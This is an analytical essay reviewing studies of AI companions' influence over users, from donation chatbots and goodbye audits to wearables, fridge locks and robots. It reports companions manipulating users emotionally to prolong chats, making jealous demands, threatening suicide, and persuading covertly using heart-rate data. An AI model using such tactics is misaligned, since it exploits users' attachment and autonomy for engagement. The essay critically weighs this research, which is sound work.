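If attachment made people comply, they might do more of what a chatbot asked when they liked it more. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people spend three minutes with one of eight versions of a chatbot raising money for wildlife. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each participant then received a virtual €10 and decided how much to donate.

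People who talked to a pessimistic version of the chatbot felt worse, trusted it less and thought it less competent than those who talked to an optimistic version. They still gave slightly more money, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Across the whole group, people who felt closer to the chatbot gave more, by about €1 for each step on a seven-step scale. This does not establish that closeness caused the larger donations, because Genç and colleagues did not randomise closeness and asked about it only after the donation. Someone who cares about wildlife may both give more and warm to a chatbot that seems to share the concern. Donating could also increase closeness, since someone who has just given away €8 has a reason to think well of whoever asked for it.

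Several of the same researchers had already tested emotional language and images in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (2025). According to Wei and colleagues, the two experiments changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. Genç and colleagues describe the earlier result inconsistently. They write in one passage that the chatbot's attitude affected trust but not donations, and in another that people were more inclined to give to an optimistic chatbot, so the earlier experiment is weak evidence either way.

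The 2026 result is also weak evidence against an effect of attachment. Three minutes is too short to become attached to a charity's chatbot. The charity was fictional and the money was virtual, so giving cost participants nothing, and with about 45 people per version the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The result does undermine the assumption that warmer feelings lead to greater compliance. A trial showing that people trust a friendlier companion more doesn't show that they will do more of what it says.

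### An experiment that would isolate attachment

To find out whether attachment itself makes people comply, researchers would have to randomise how attached people become, make the same request of everyone and record who carries it out. Kirk and colleagues have shown how to do the first part by randomly assigning people a warmer or cooler companion for a month. A questionnaire could then show whether the warmer group had become more attached.

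Both groups should get the request in exactly the same words, because a warm companion would normally ask warmly, and charming wording may work on anybody. The request might be to take a 20-minute walk before dinner, which a watch could verify, much as trials of health coaches count steps. Half of each group should get the request from the companion and the other half from an ordinary notification.

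Suppose (the figures are invented) that 40% of the warm group and 30% of the cool group go for the walk when the companion asks, but 25% of each group go when the request comes in a notification. The warm group's ten-point lead would then appear only when the companion asked. If the warm group also went more often than the cool group after the notification, a month of pleasant conversation might have made them more agreeable in general. Even comparing 40% with 30% would take about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so Gressel and colleagues' 22 volunteers were far too few. A trial the size of Kirk and colleagues' would be large enough.

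However, people may agree to take a walk because it is good for them, rather than because they are attached to the companion. Researchers could add a second request that doesn't benefit the user, such as giving up part of a bonus, to see whether people would do something purely for the companion's sake.

Even then, the warm manner might make people comply for some reason other than attachment. Researchers could check by varying the dose of warmth, because attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial was strongest at a moderate dose. If attachment makes people comply, compliance should peak at about the same dose. If compliance kept rising up to the maximum dose, the cause would more likely be something else about the way a warm model talks.

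De Freitas proposes a related experiment. Researchers would strengthen people's attachment by personalising the companion, having them talk to it repeatedly, or having the person and the companion confide in each other. The companion would then show distress when the person tried to leave. He predicts that more attached people would stay longer, because they have more to lose, but he reports no test of this. Such appeals already keep members of the general public chatting for longer, so the experiment would measure how much attachment adds. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about diet, since staying in a conversation for a few more minutes is much easier than changing what one eats.

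Kirk and colleagues' own trial partly answers this question. They found a small rise in reliance, which includes acting on the AI's advice. This suggests that a month of short chats with a warm model gives it little extra influence over the average person. But the participants reported their own reliance in a questionnaire, which is much weaker evidence than giving all of them the same request and seeing who does it.

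Stronger attachments are harder to study. Gressel and colleagues limited their experiment to a week to reduce the ethical risks of attachment and deception, and an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers make people dependent on a companion to see what they will do for it. Researchers could instead recruit people who have used a companion for years and randomise only whether the request comes from the companion or a notification. This would measure the companion's influence over people already attached to it, but it could not show that attachment caused that influence, because people who find it hard to say no may also be more likely to become attached.

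## What do companions do when a user tries to leave?

Researchers have often found companions asking users to keep talking, usually just after the user has said goodbye. Longer conversations benefit companies that make money from subscriptions or advertising. These companies also have a stronger way to influence users than asking them to stay, because they can change the companion or take it away.

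### How six apps answer a goodbye

Julian De Freitas and two colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg" (got to go). Most people close the app without saying goodbye. A farewell appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 12% of 20,810 with a wellness companion called Flourish, and in 12% of 2,198 with a companion from the researchers' own work on loneliness. The rate passed 50% in the longest conversations. The researchers concluded that more involved users are more likely to say goodbye, but they searched whole conversations, and longer ones have more places where a "bye" could appear.

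The researchers then audited Flourish and five other popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people independently judged whether each of the 1,200 replies, 200 per app, was emotionally manipulative.

PolyBuzz manipulated users in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 27% and Chai in 14%. Flourish never did. The well-known figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Sources describing this same audit word the figure differently. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gives "more than 37 percent" and quotes De Freitas saying that he and his colleagues had expected far less. Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) rounds it up to nearly 40%. The most recent source,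 HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), gives "over one-third" in its announcement of a talk by De Freitas in August.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some replies used two. The table shows how common each tactic was and how long people in a later experiment stayed after receiving the example.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the goodbye |
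|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm (in words) and says "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds |
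| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as though the user had said nothing | 3% | Not tested |
| None (comparison group) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds |

These replies came after only four exchanges, so the apps do not limit such tactics to users who are already attached. A companion can work without them, as Flourish does. Flourish is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as to profit, and the researchers had predicted that it would behave better.

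It is less clear that the other companies planned what their apps said. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous lover will protest at a goodbye whatever the company intended. That explanation fits Replika less well, because it gives each user a single companion and almost a third of its replies were still manipulative. The audit is more than a year old, so the apps may have changed since.

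### What keeps people in the chat

Three experiments followed, with about 3,450 American adults after exclusions, although the researchers give the number as 3,300 in their summary. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. They then saw a pop-up saying their time was up and had to choose one of three farewells. Jessie answered with a plain goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. People could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

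All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The strongest was the promise of "one more thing", after which people sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the plain goodbye. The claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14-fold" comes from this result. The multiple is so large because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost no further messages. The gain in time was 82 seconds.

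People in this experiment said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, so they may have been happy to carry on. But they believed they were being paid a flat fee, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. The experiment doesn't show whether a real user who needs to leave would be easier or harder to delay.

People seem to have stayed out of curiosity more than enjoyment. The second experiment compared the "one more thing" message with a plain goodbye, and people enjoyed the two about equally (57 and 58 out of 100 after a 15-minute chat) but were much more curious after the first (68 against 52). In a sample of conversations from the first experiment that had continued past the goodbye, everyone in the "one more thing" group had asked what the thing was.

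The clingier messages instead made people angry, and angry people wrote more without staying longer, often just to tell Jessie off. "Are you threatening me?" asked one person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm. Across all the tactics, 43% of the sampled conversations contained a polite reply, and one person offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. The researchers assigned the messages at random but only asked about people's feelings afterwards, so the evidence that the tactics prolong a chat is stronger than the evidence about why.

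Guilt did not account for any of the extra time. The researchers had expected it to matter little, because people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to, and nobody had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. The result is therefore not strong evidence against the idea that companions keep people from leaving by triggering their caregiving response.

In the second experiment, 1,160 participants talked to the companion for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the length of the conversation made no difference to how well the companion kept them from leaving. The experiment is sometimes taken as a test of whether people are easier to keep after a longer relationship, but 15 minutes is too short to show that, and the researchers tested only the appeal to curiosity, which should work on a stranger. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would matter for Ruth, in which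 a companion that someone has used for two years says it needs them.

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The plain goodbye scored 46 out of 100, "I need you" scored 70, and the reply with the grabbed arm scored 74. The "one more thing" message scored 43, no worse than the plain goodbye. People who read it were also no more inclined than those who read the plain goodbye to warn others about the app or to think the company deserved to be sued. A company that wanted longer conversations could therefore use this message, the most effective of the five tactics, with little damage to its reputation.

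De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His own data are a little more encouraging, because readers rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, though it didn't put them off the app. The HBS AI Institute also mentions a newer finding that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they sense an intent to manipulate. People who have waited several times for "one more thing" and got little may start to sense that intent. If so, the effect would shrink with use, but these experiments tested only one goodbye per person.

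### Partners who object, plead and threaten

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Some used romance apps, while others had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. The relationships had lasted between one month and two years, and ten were ongoing. Thirteen people also shared excerpts from their chats.

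The companions often asked users for care. When one man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed the support. She said her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything", but she did leave. When she logged in years later to find excerpts for the study, it told her it had missed her.

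Two women's companions responded with something closer to jealousy. One woman told her companion on Character.ai that she was putting on a dress for a party, and it told her to change because the dress would attract attention. When she later tried to break up with it, it said it would kill itself if she left. She ended the relationship anyway, but the threat scared her so much that she is afraid to try another. The other woman's companion reacted badly to her having a human boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". While she was visiting his city, she got phone notifications asking why she was with a person instead of the companion.

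A third woman's companion would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages for the day, and the app then prompted her to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface designs that exploit the human impulse to build and look after relationships so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. Some are older than chatbots. Many websites, for instance, make people who decline an offer click on a line suggesting they have let somebody down. These patterns differ from tricks that rely on confusion, such as a hidden "unsubscribe" button, because they can make leaving feel unkind even to someone who knows how to do it.

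The definition depends on whose interests the behaviour serves, which is hard to tell from a chat log. The paywall after a quarrel fits well. The suicide threat fits less well, because a user had based that character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, and it may have been acting the part. The company also gained nothing obvious from frightening a customer into giving up AI relationships. The message was still unacceptable, and Chen and Hiniker reasonably say that companions need safeguards against such threats. But the case weakens their broader claim that companions are "designed" to hold on to users, since they studied what companions said and had no evidence from inside the companies.

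Sixteen interviews are enough to show that companions on several platforms have done these things, and they give a better idea of how it feels than any of the experiments with Jessie. They can't show how common the behaviour is. Even in a random sample of 16, one suicide threat would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 30%. The researchers instead recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese app RedNote, and wrote to people who had already posted about their relationships. People with a dramatic story are probably more likely to post and to volunteer. The participants also chose which excerpts to share, and the woman with the jealous notifications shared none, so her account relies on memory.

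In the same interviews, the companion that had asked its user to stay also responded more gently. When she said she would like to go out and meet people, it told her that this might be good for her and that she would always have it in the meantime.

### When the company takes the companion away

The company that runs a companion can also end the relationship. In 2023, Replika's owner removed the app's erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews a case study in which users saw the change as equivalent to their companion's death. They also felt betrayed by the company, which had sold them a relationship and then changed their companion.

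How much power this gives a company depends partly on whether users can take their companion elsewhere. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on a rival service. Others thought of it as bound to that one app and grieved for it as they would for someone who had died. Unlike the first group, these users can't threaten to take their companion to a competitor.

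The largest dispute of this kind concerned GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew it from most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an older option, according to Lai, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) adds that it did so for paying users.

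The reprieve ended after six months, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Even during those six months, users did not always get the model they had picked. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional. People who went to GPT-4o for comfort were therefore most likely to be switched to another model when they wanted comfort.

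The protest involved more than grief. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found signs of emotional attachment in 27%, while 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks. Many objected on principle to losing the choice. The posts came from just 381 accounts, about four each, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's other users, and people may exaggerate when posting for an audience. The campaign lasted for months, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. In them, people defended what they had built up with the model over time and disputed that its successors were adequate replacements.

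*Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. The argument has some merit, because if a model turned out to be harmful, its most attached users might be the last to accept its removal. But the campaign to keep GPT-4o is not evidence that the model tried to protect itself. People can campaign to save something without its encouragement, as they do for libraries and television series. The posts show what users wanted, but they can't establish whether the model encouraged them.

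OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to prefer the newer model. It listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5, and it had already had to withdraw one GPT-4o update that flattered people too much. A provider that discovers its companion is making people dependent can't fix the problem painlessly, because the users who most need the change will suffer most from it. Gradual changes with plenty of notice would presumably hurt less than an overnight switch, though the two weeks' notice in February did not prevent a second round of protest.

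In principle, a company could use the threat of removal to control users, by keeping an old companion running only for those who paid more, shared their health data or followed a programme. OpenAI came close to the first when it restored GPT-4o for paying customers, though charging for an older product is ordinary business. Neither OpenAI nor Replika's owner offered the old companion back in return for changes in sleep or diet. Both cases show how much a provider can hurt attached users, and the first round of #keep4o also shows that enough users acting together can make a provider back down.

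### How far the hold reaches

The strongest tactic in the farewell experiments added 82 seconds to a chat. If Ruth said goodbye to her companion five times a day and the tactic worked every time, she would spend nearly seven extra minutes a day on her phone, or about 40 hours a year. A company selling advertising would benefit from those hours. The delays would not give the companion control over her day, though she might lose a little sleep if the last goodbye came at bedtime.

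AI companions may also have a weaker hold on users than the word "addictive" suggests. De Freitas cites a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. A follow-up four weeks after the trial ended found the word games more habit-forming. But the researchers assigned people to the companion, and someone who seeks one out because they are lonely may find it harder to stop using.

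Chen and Hiniker's interviews come closer to everyday life, and their results are mixed. A man who wanted to leave Kindroid, an app with animated companions, kept going back because the faces seemed so alive. The woman whose companion threatened suicide left him. The woman with the jealous companion still went to see her boyfriend, but she had started to disguise who he was, and she was still with the companion when the researchers spoke to her. People living with a controlling partner often choose their words to avoid displeasing them. The companion's jealousy had changed what she told it but, as far as her account goes, not where she went or whom she saw.

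## What can a device on the body or in the home do that a chat app cannot?

The woman who passed her boyfriend off as her "boy best friend" succeeded because her companion relied on what she told it. A device that tracked her location or heard her conversations would have been harder to fool. Companion devices collect data about the user throughout the day and can use it to choose when to speak, and some can act in the world themselves. Phones already do some of this, because they have sensors and an app can read data from a watch if the owner allows it. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it grows as people add devices.

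### What the sensors pick up

Watches and rings record movement, heart rate and sleep, and some earbuds also measure heart rate. Blood-pressure cuffs, glucose monitors and smart scales supply more medical detail. According to Gizmodo's *The First Successful AI Wearable Won't Be Your Friend*, some headbands record the brain's electrical activity during sleep. Pendants and other portable companions rely more on microphones and cameras. Muse Charm, a pocket device for Meta's AI agent Muse, has a camera on each side. Meta promises in *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) that the cameras take pictures only when the user asks or taps the screen. In the home, the tabletop robot ElliQ detects when its owner comes into the room, according to Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026).

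A companion can infer only a limited amount from these data. *Designing Mobile and Wearable Sensor-Fused Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing* (Lee, Fonseca and Akhtar, 2026) distinguishes between what a device measures, what an algorithm infers and what the data mean to the user. Movement is the easiest to measure, although a watch left on the bedside table will make an active day look idle. The reason for a quiet day is harder to determine. Ruth may have moved less because she had a visitor, and Lee and colleagues warn that a low step count is not direct evidence of poor motivation, depression or illness.

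Meals are harder to detect. A glucose monitor can register a rise after someone eats, but it can't show whether they ate toast or cake. Meta's smart glasses have a feature for tracking everything the wearer eats, but it presumably misses food eaten with the glasses off. Mood is even harder to detect, because anger, excitement, coffee or climbing stairs can all make the heart race.

A companion has one advantage over an ordinary fitness tracker because it can ask questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that it could mention that the user has moved less than usual and ask whether something got in the way. Someone who is attached to the companion will probably answer honestly, and the answer can explain the change in a way the sensor data couldn't.

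Wearable data can also help predict how a person's body will respond to a change of habits. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues at Google Research (2026) trained a model on data from almost 97,000 people to forecast measurements such as resting heart rate over several weeks, given different amounts of walking, sleep and exercise. A coaching agent then used the forecasts to write a 12-week plan, weighing the expected benefit against the effort the plan would take for that person. In blind comparisons, lifestyle coaches preferred these plans to ones based only on past data 71% of the time.

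The coaches judged plans written from old records, so no one has shown that people would follow the plans or get healthier. The forecasts are also based on observing what people did. People who walk more are often healthier to begin with, so the model may overestimate how much walking improves health. Still, an estimate of how much change a person will tolerate would help any companion influence them, whether the influence is helpful or harmful.

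### A chatbot with access to the pulse

A companion that could tell how someone was reacting as it spoke might also be more persuasive. Wei and colleagues tested this with a virtual-reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. Each of their 24 participants had four conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

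While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Even the higher score is just below the middle of the scale. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions shifted at least one point towards the chatbot's view 53% of the time with sensing (25 of 47) and 26% of the time without it (12 of 46). Sensing increased the average shift by 0.57 points, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point.

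The experiment can't establish that the chatbot read people's emotions and used them, because the researchers introduced the data and the instruction to adapt together. In a small preliminary test that compared the two, judges saw signs that replies responded to emotion 99.6% of the time when the model had both, 15% with the instruction alone and 3% with the data alone. The model therefore needed both to adapt visibly and consistently, but it may have adapted to a wrong guess about the person's emotions. Researchers could check this by giving the model the same instruction with somebody else's heart rate. If it was just as persuasive, the sensor would be contributing little more than a prompt to vary its tone.

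Another possible explanation is that people find plain statements more convincing than a string of questions, regardless of their pulse. With sensing on, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off.

After the researchers revealed the sensing, its advantage in the persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. People may discount arguments from a chatbot they know is monitoring them, but the disclosure always came halfway through, so they may also have been getting tired of arguing. The effect on their opinions didn't clearly shrink. If that held up in a larger study, it would be worrying, because a warning would make people think less of the arguments without protecting them from the influence. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

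The experiment covered everyday topics such as education and social media, and the participants, all recruited through a university, had no history with the chatbot. It gives reason to run the same test with health advice and a companion people already know. Because of these limits, and especially because a watch can't measure Ruth's pupils, the experiment is not yet evidence that her watch could persuade her to do anything.

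### Choosing the moment

A chat app usually waits for someone to open it or sends a reminder at a set time. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a health programme that uses current data about a person to decide when to prompt them and what to say. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* describes Nahum-Shani and colleagues' standard framework, which divides such a programme into six parts. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates the six parts with a programme for people giving up smoking. The table compares that programme with a talking fridge lock that Yang, Wang and colleagues built to encourage healthier eating (*Craving Checkpoint*, 2025).

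| Part | Programme for giving up smoking | Talking fridge lock |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 | Healthier eating habits |
| Near-term outcome | The person has used a self-control strategy in the past hour | The person pauses and accepts a healthy suggestion |
| Decision point | Every two hours while awake | Whenever the person goes to open the fridge |
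| Data used | The stress the person reports | The mood and hunger the person reports, the time of day and how often they have opened the fridge that day |
| Options | Suggest an easy strategy, suggest a harder one or stay silent | Different foods to suggest, with coloured light to match |
| Decision rule | "If-then" statements linking the data to an option | GPT-4o, following written instructions and three examples |

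At each decision point, the programme applies the rule to the data to pick an option. It then checks the near-term outcome, because waiting 12 weeks to learn whether someone has stopped smoking would be too slow a way to find out which prompts help.

Some programmes decide every minute whether to prompt the user, which is 960 decisions in a 16-hour day. The systematic review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* includes 11 studies that used such programmes. Most of the time the right decision is to send nothing. A programme for Ruth might wait until she had been sitting for an hour, the rain had stopped and she was at home, and then suggest a walk. Existing programmes combine such data. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity* covers 12 designs. Most use a watch, an activity tracker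 or a phone, and some add the weather or the person's location.

The systematic review found only one study in which the prompt included the reason it had appeared. Leaving out the reason hardly matters for a suggestion to get out of a chair, but someone who doesn't know why a message came when it did will find it hard to notice if the timing exploits a weak moment.

The fridge lock shows how this works with a companion's voice. The user turns one dial to choose from 12 moods, such as bored, calm or sad, and another to rate their hunger from 1 to 10. GPT-4o receives the answers and a list of what is in the fridge, and a synthetic voice suggests a food, such as fruit with yogurt. The user replies aloud. If they decline, GPT-4o receives a summary of their recent choices and writes an encouraging follow-up. The device also announces how many healthy choices the user has made that week, and it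 sometimes plays a surprise light show after three healthy choices in a row.

The device has a motor that holds the fridge door, and it asks again after the user has said no, so Yang and colleagues are being generous when they describe it as gentle and "without enforcing control". Still, people who want help to stop opening the fridge out of boredom need some friction, and the three people who tried the prototype for a day said it helped. They liked it less when they were cooking and needed to open the door several times. The lock treats every opening alike and, unlike the smoking programme, has no option to stay silent. A one-day trial with three people can't show whether they ate better, though there is better evidence on whether prompts of this kind improve health.

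The choice of decision rule may matter more than the lock, because anyone can read an if-then rule and object to it, whereas no one can know in advance what GPT-4o will say to a sad person at the fridge at 11 pm. Even conventional programmes are becoming harder to inspect. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* notes that their designers increasingly use AI methods to tune the rules, and the result then depends on what those methods are set to maximise. A record of the moods in which someone gives in to temptation would be as useful to a company selling ice cream as to a dietitian.

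ElliQ already uses timing in people's homes, though in a simpler way. When its owner comes into the room each morning, it greets them and asks how they slept and what they plan to do. Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old in the Bronx, told Origo that if she mentions a sore back, the robot asks about it later. People who received ElliQ through New York State's programme interact with it 41 times a day on average. Many of those interactions may be just a question about the weather, but they give the robot far more chances to suggest something than a nurse has at a weekly appointment.

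### From advice to actuators

Advice works only if the user acts on it, and some companions now carry out part of the task themselves. Muse books appointments and fills online grocery carts. IBTimes UK's *Meta's $299 Muse Charm Goes on Sale* says that Americans could buy the Charm itself by asking Muse to order it. ElliQ helps users schedule video appointments with a doctor, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*.

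These are ordinary conveniences, but whoever fills the grocery cart has a lot of influence over what a household eats. Ruth would notice if her companion left out the biscuits she asked for, and she could go and buy some. If it chose smaller packets every week without telling her, she might not notice for months.

A robot can also bring food or drink to the person. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026) describes a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in the New Hampshire home of Brian Marquis, who has dementia after a brain injury. He and his wife, Brenda, call it Robbie. Several times a day, it comes out to ask whether he wants to exercise and to remind him to eat lunch or drink water. GOOD's *A dementia patient and his wife got their lives back* reports that it can also fetch a water bottle from the fridge. Some of its prompts start when he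 enters a particular room, such as the bathroom. A university laboratory runs the robot as a research project. The prompting has given the couple more freedom, since Brenda can now go out to play mahjong without worrying about leaving him alone.

Pill dispensers, locks and insulin pumps act physically, so they can affect a person's health more directly than a chat app can. UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) announces research on whether such a device helps people keep to their medication at home. Many smart speakers can already lock a front door if the owner has connected the two, but they normally do so on command or on a schedule, without deciding for themselves that someone should stay in. The talking fridge lock, which requires a person to have a conversation before they can get to their food, began as a course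 project at Cornell University. Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose using a glucose sensor have been on sale for years, but specialised control software sets the dose, not a chatbot.

As of late 2026, people can buy a companion that gives advice, orders food and makes appointments. The best-known companion devices, including Muse Charm, ElliQ and the Friend pendant, don't come with a door lock or an insulin pump. A smaller company may sell a companion that does, and an owner with some technical skill could probably build one, so the lack of a lock or pump in the best-known devices is not much of a safeguard.

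With each of these steps, the companion needs less cooperation from the user. Ruth still has to take the walk it suggests, eat the food it orders and swallow the pills it dispenses. But a locked door stops her whether she agrees or not, and a pump can change her blood sugar while she sleeps. A companion that controls the lock can confine her even if she isn't fond of it, though fondness may be why she connected the lock. Mistakes also become harder to undo, since she can cancel an appointment but an insulin overdose can kill her.

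### What is on the market in late 2026

When Friend advertised its companion pendant across the New York subway in 2025, people defaced the posters, and one wrote "Call your mom." Gizmodo concluded that if AI wearables ever became popular, it would be as specialised tools, particularly for health. Friend released a new version in July 2026 that can talk aloud and costs $249 (Popa, *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*, 2026). The company has also introduced a subscription for memory (PYMNTS, *Friend's Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI's Screenless Future a Voice*, 2026). The pendant might therefore remember less about an attached user who stopped paying, which gives the company some of the leverage that Replika's owner had.

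Muse Charm went on sale in December 2026 for $299. Its small screen shows a cartoon character whose name, look and voice the user chooses. The character's outfits and animations change with use, and Meta promises that "the more you do together, the more its personality comes through". Like a Tamagotchi, it rewards people for spending time with it, though nothing in Meta's description suggests that the character suffers if they don't. Mark Zuckerberg says more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up a Muse agent within about six weeks of its launch. It is unclear how many of them want to carry a Charm, which Meta's technology chief has called an "exploration". OpenAI's device had not yet been released in September, when Wallpaper's *From Meta's cute 'Tamagotchi' to the Comu Action Pro* surveyed the field.

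The Oura Ring 5, which starts at $399, and Google's Fitbit Air are health wearables, each with an AI assistant that gives personal health advice. Their makers present them as coaches, not friends. But by Knox and colleagues' definition, a coach becomes a companion if someone turns to it for company, and these coaches already have the sensors and the focus on health that Friend lacks. Gizmodo may therefore be wrong to treat health tools and companions as separate products, even if it may be right that few people want to wear a companion around their neck.

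AI toys are sold for much younger users. In November 2026, the consumer group PIRG published tests of seven. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that one, the Ropet Kamomo, took pictures unexpectedly even in its children's mode. Another, the GoLabs AI Panda, listed places to find knives in a home. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the Panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and that restarting it didn't restore its safeguards once they had failed. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the toys PIRG had flagged. PIRG also found that a robot called Miko 3 no longer becomes clingy when a child leaves, so at least one maker has removed that behaviour from a product already on sale.

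Home robots that hold a conversation remain rare. New York State has placed about 900 ElliQ robots with older people and has a waiting list of about 300. It has also given out more than 40,000 robotic pets, which offer company but don't give advice. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) were recruiting older people to try ElliQ for reminders and wellness check-ins. Humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, and one that fell over could injure a frail user.

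## Can a companion change what people eat, how much they move and whether they take their medicine?

Many of the devices now on sale remind people to walk, eat or take their pills, as families do. Psychologists call this health-related social control, a term that covers any attempt to influence another person's health habits, such as a wife persuading her husband to drink less. "Control" has a much weaker meaning here than in "coercive control". Positive forms encourage people or give them useful information, while negative forms criticise or pressure them. Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025) note in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* that the positive forms generally work better. Pressure can backfire because people may resist if they feel it threatens their freedom.

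Requests can also be target-focused, appealing to the person's own health ("This will be good for you"), or relationship-focused, appealing to what the two people mean to each other ("I'd be happier if you ate healthier"). Between humans, relationship-focused requests have tended to work better, even unpleasant ones such as "I'm not sure I can stay with you if you keep smoking." Ruth's companion would be making an unpleasant relationship-focused request if it refused to talk to her until she went for a walk.

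### Standing up to please a robot

Xu and colleagues tested the two appeals with Misty, a small robot with big eyes and a childlike voice, which an experimenter secretly operated from another room. In the study, 135 people each sat on a sofa and played a guessing game with Misty for about ten minutes. Misty then said it needed five minutes to prepare a questionnaire and encouraged them to stand up and walk around while they waited. It told half of them that doing so would make it happy, and the other half that research shows active breaks improve health.

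People who heard that walking would make Misty happy stayed on their feet for 207 seconds on average, compared with 164 seconds for those who heard about their health. About 37% of the first group and 18% of the second kept going for the whole break. About nine in ten people in each group stood up, so the emotional appeal mainly affected how long they kept going.

An extra 43 seconds is a small effect, and people lost nothing by complying. Misty also looked slightly worried when it made the emotional appeal, so its expression may have contributed to the effect. Every participant heard one of the two appeals, so the experiment can't show how many would have got up without one.

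People didn't find the emotional appeal more manipulative, even though the robot has no happiness to protect. Both groups scored about 2.5 out of 7 on a scale that included the statement "The robot tried to manipulate me". In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people who only watched videos of a robot found such appeals less appropriate than health advice and were less inclined to act on them. People may therefore be poor judges of how they would respond to a robot in the same room.

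Among people given a health reason to be active, each extra point of attachment to Misty on a seven-point scale went with 35 more seconds of activity. Among those told it would make Misty happy, attachment made no difference. This is some evidence that people follow ordinary health advice more readily from a robot they are attached to. But Xu and colleagues measured attachment after the break, and spending five minutes doing what Misty asked may have made people fonder of it. The emotional appeal seems to work even on people who feel little for the robot, perhaps because it is hard to disappoint something that looks and sounds like a small child.

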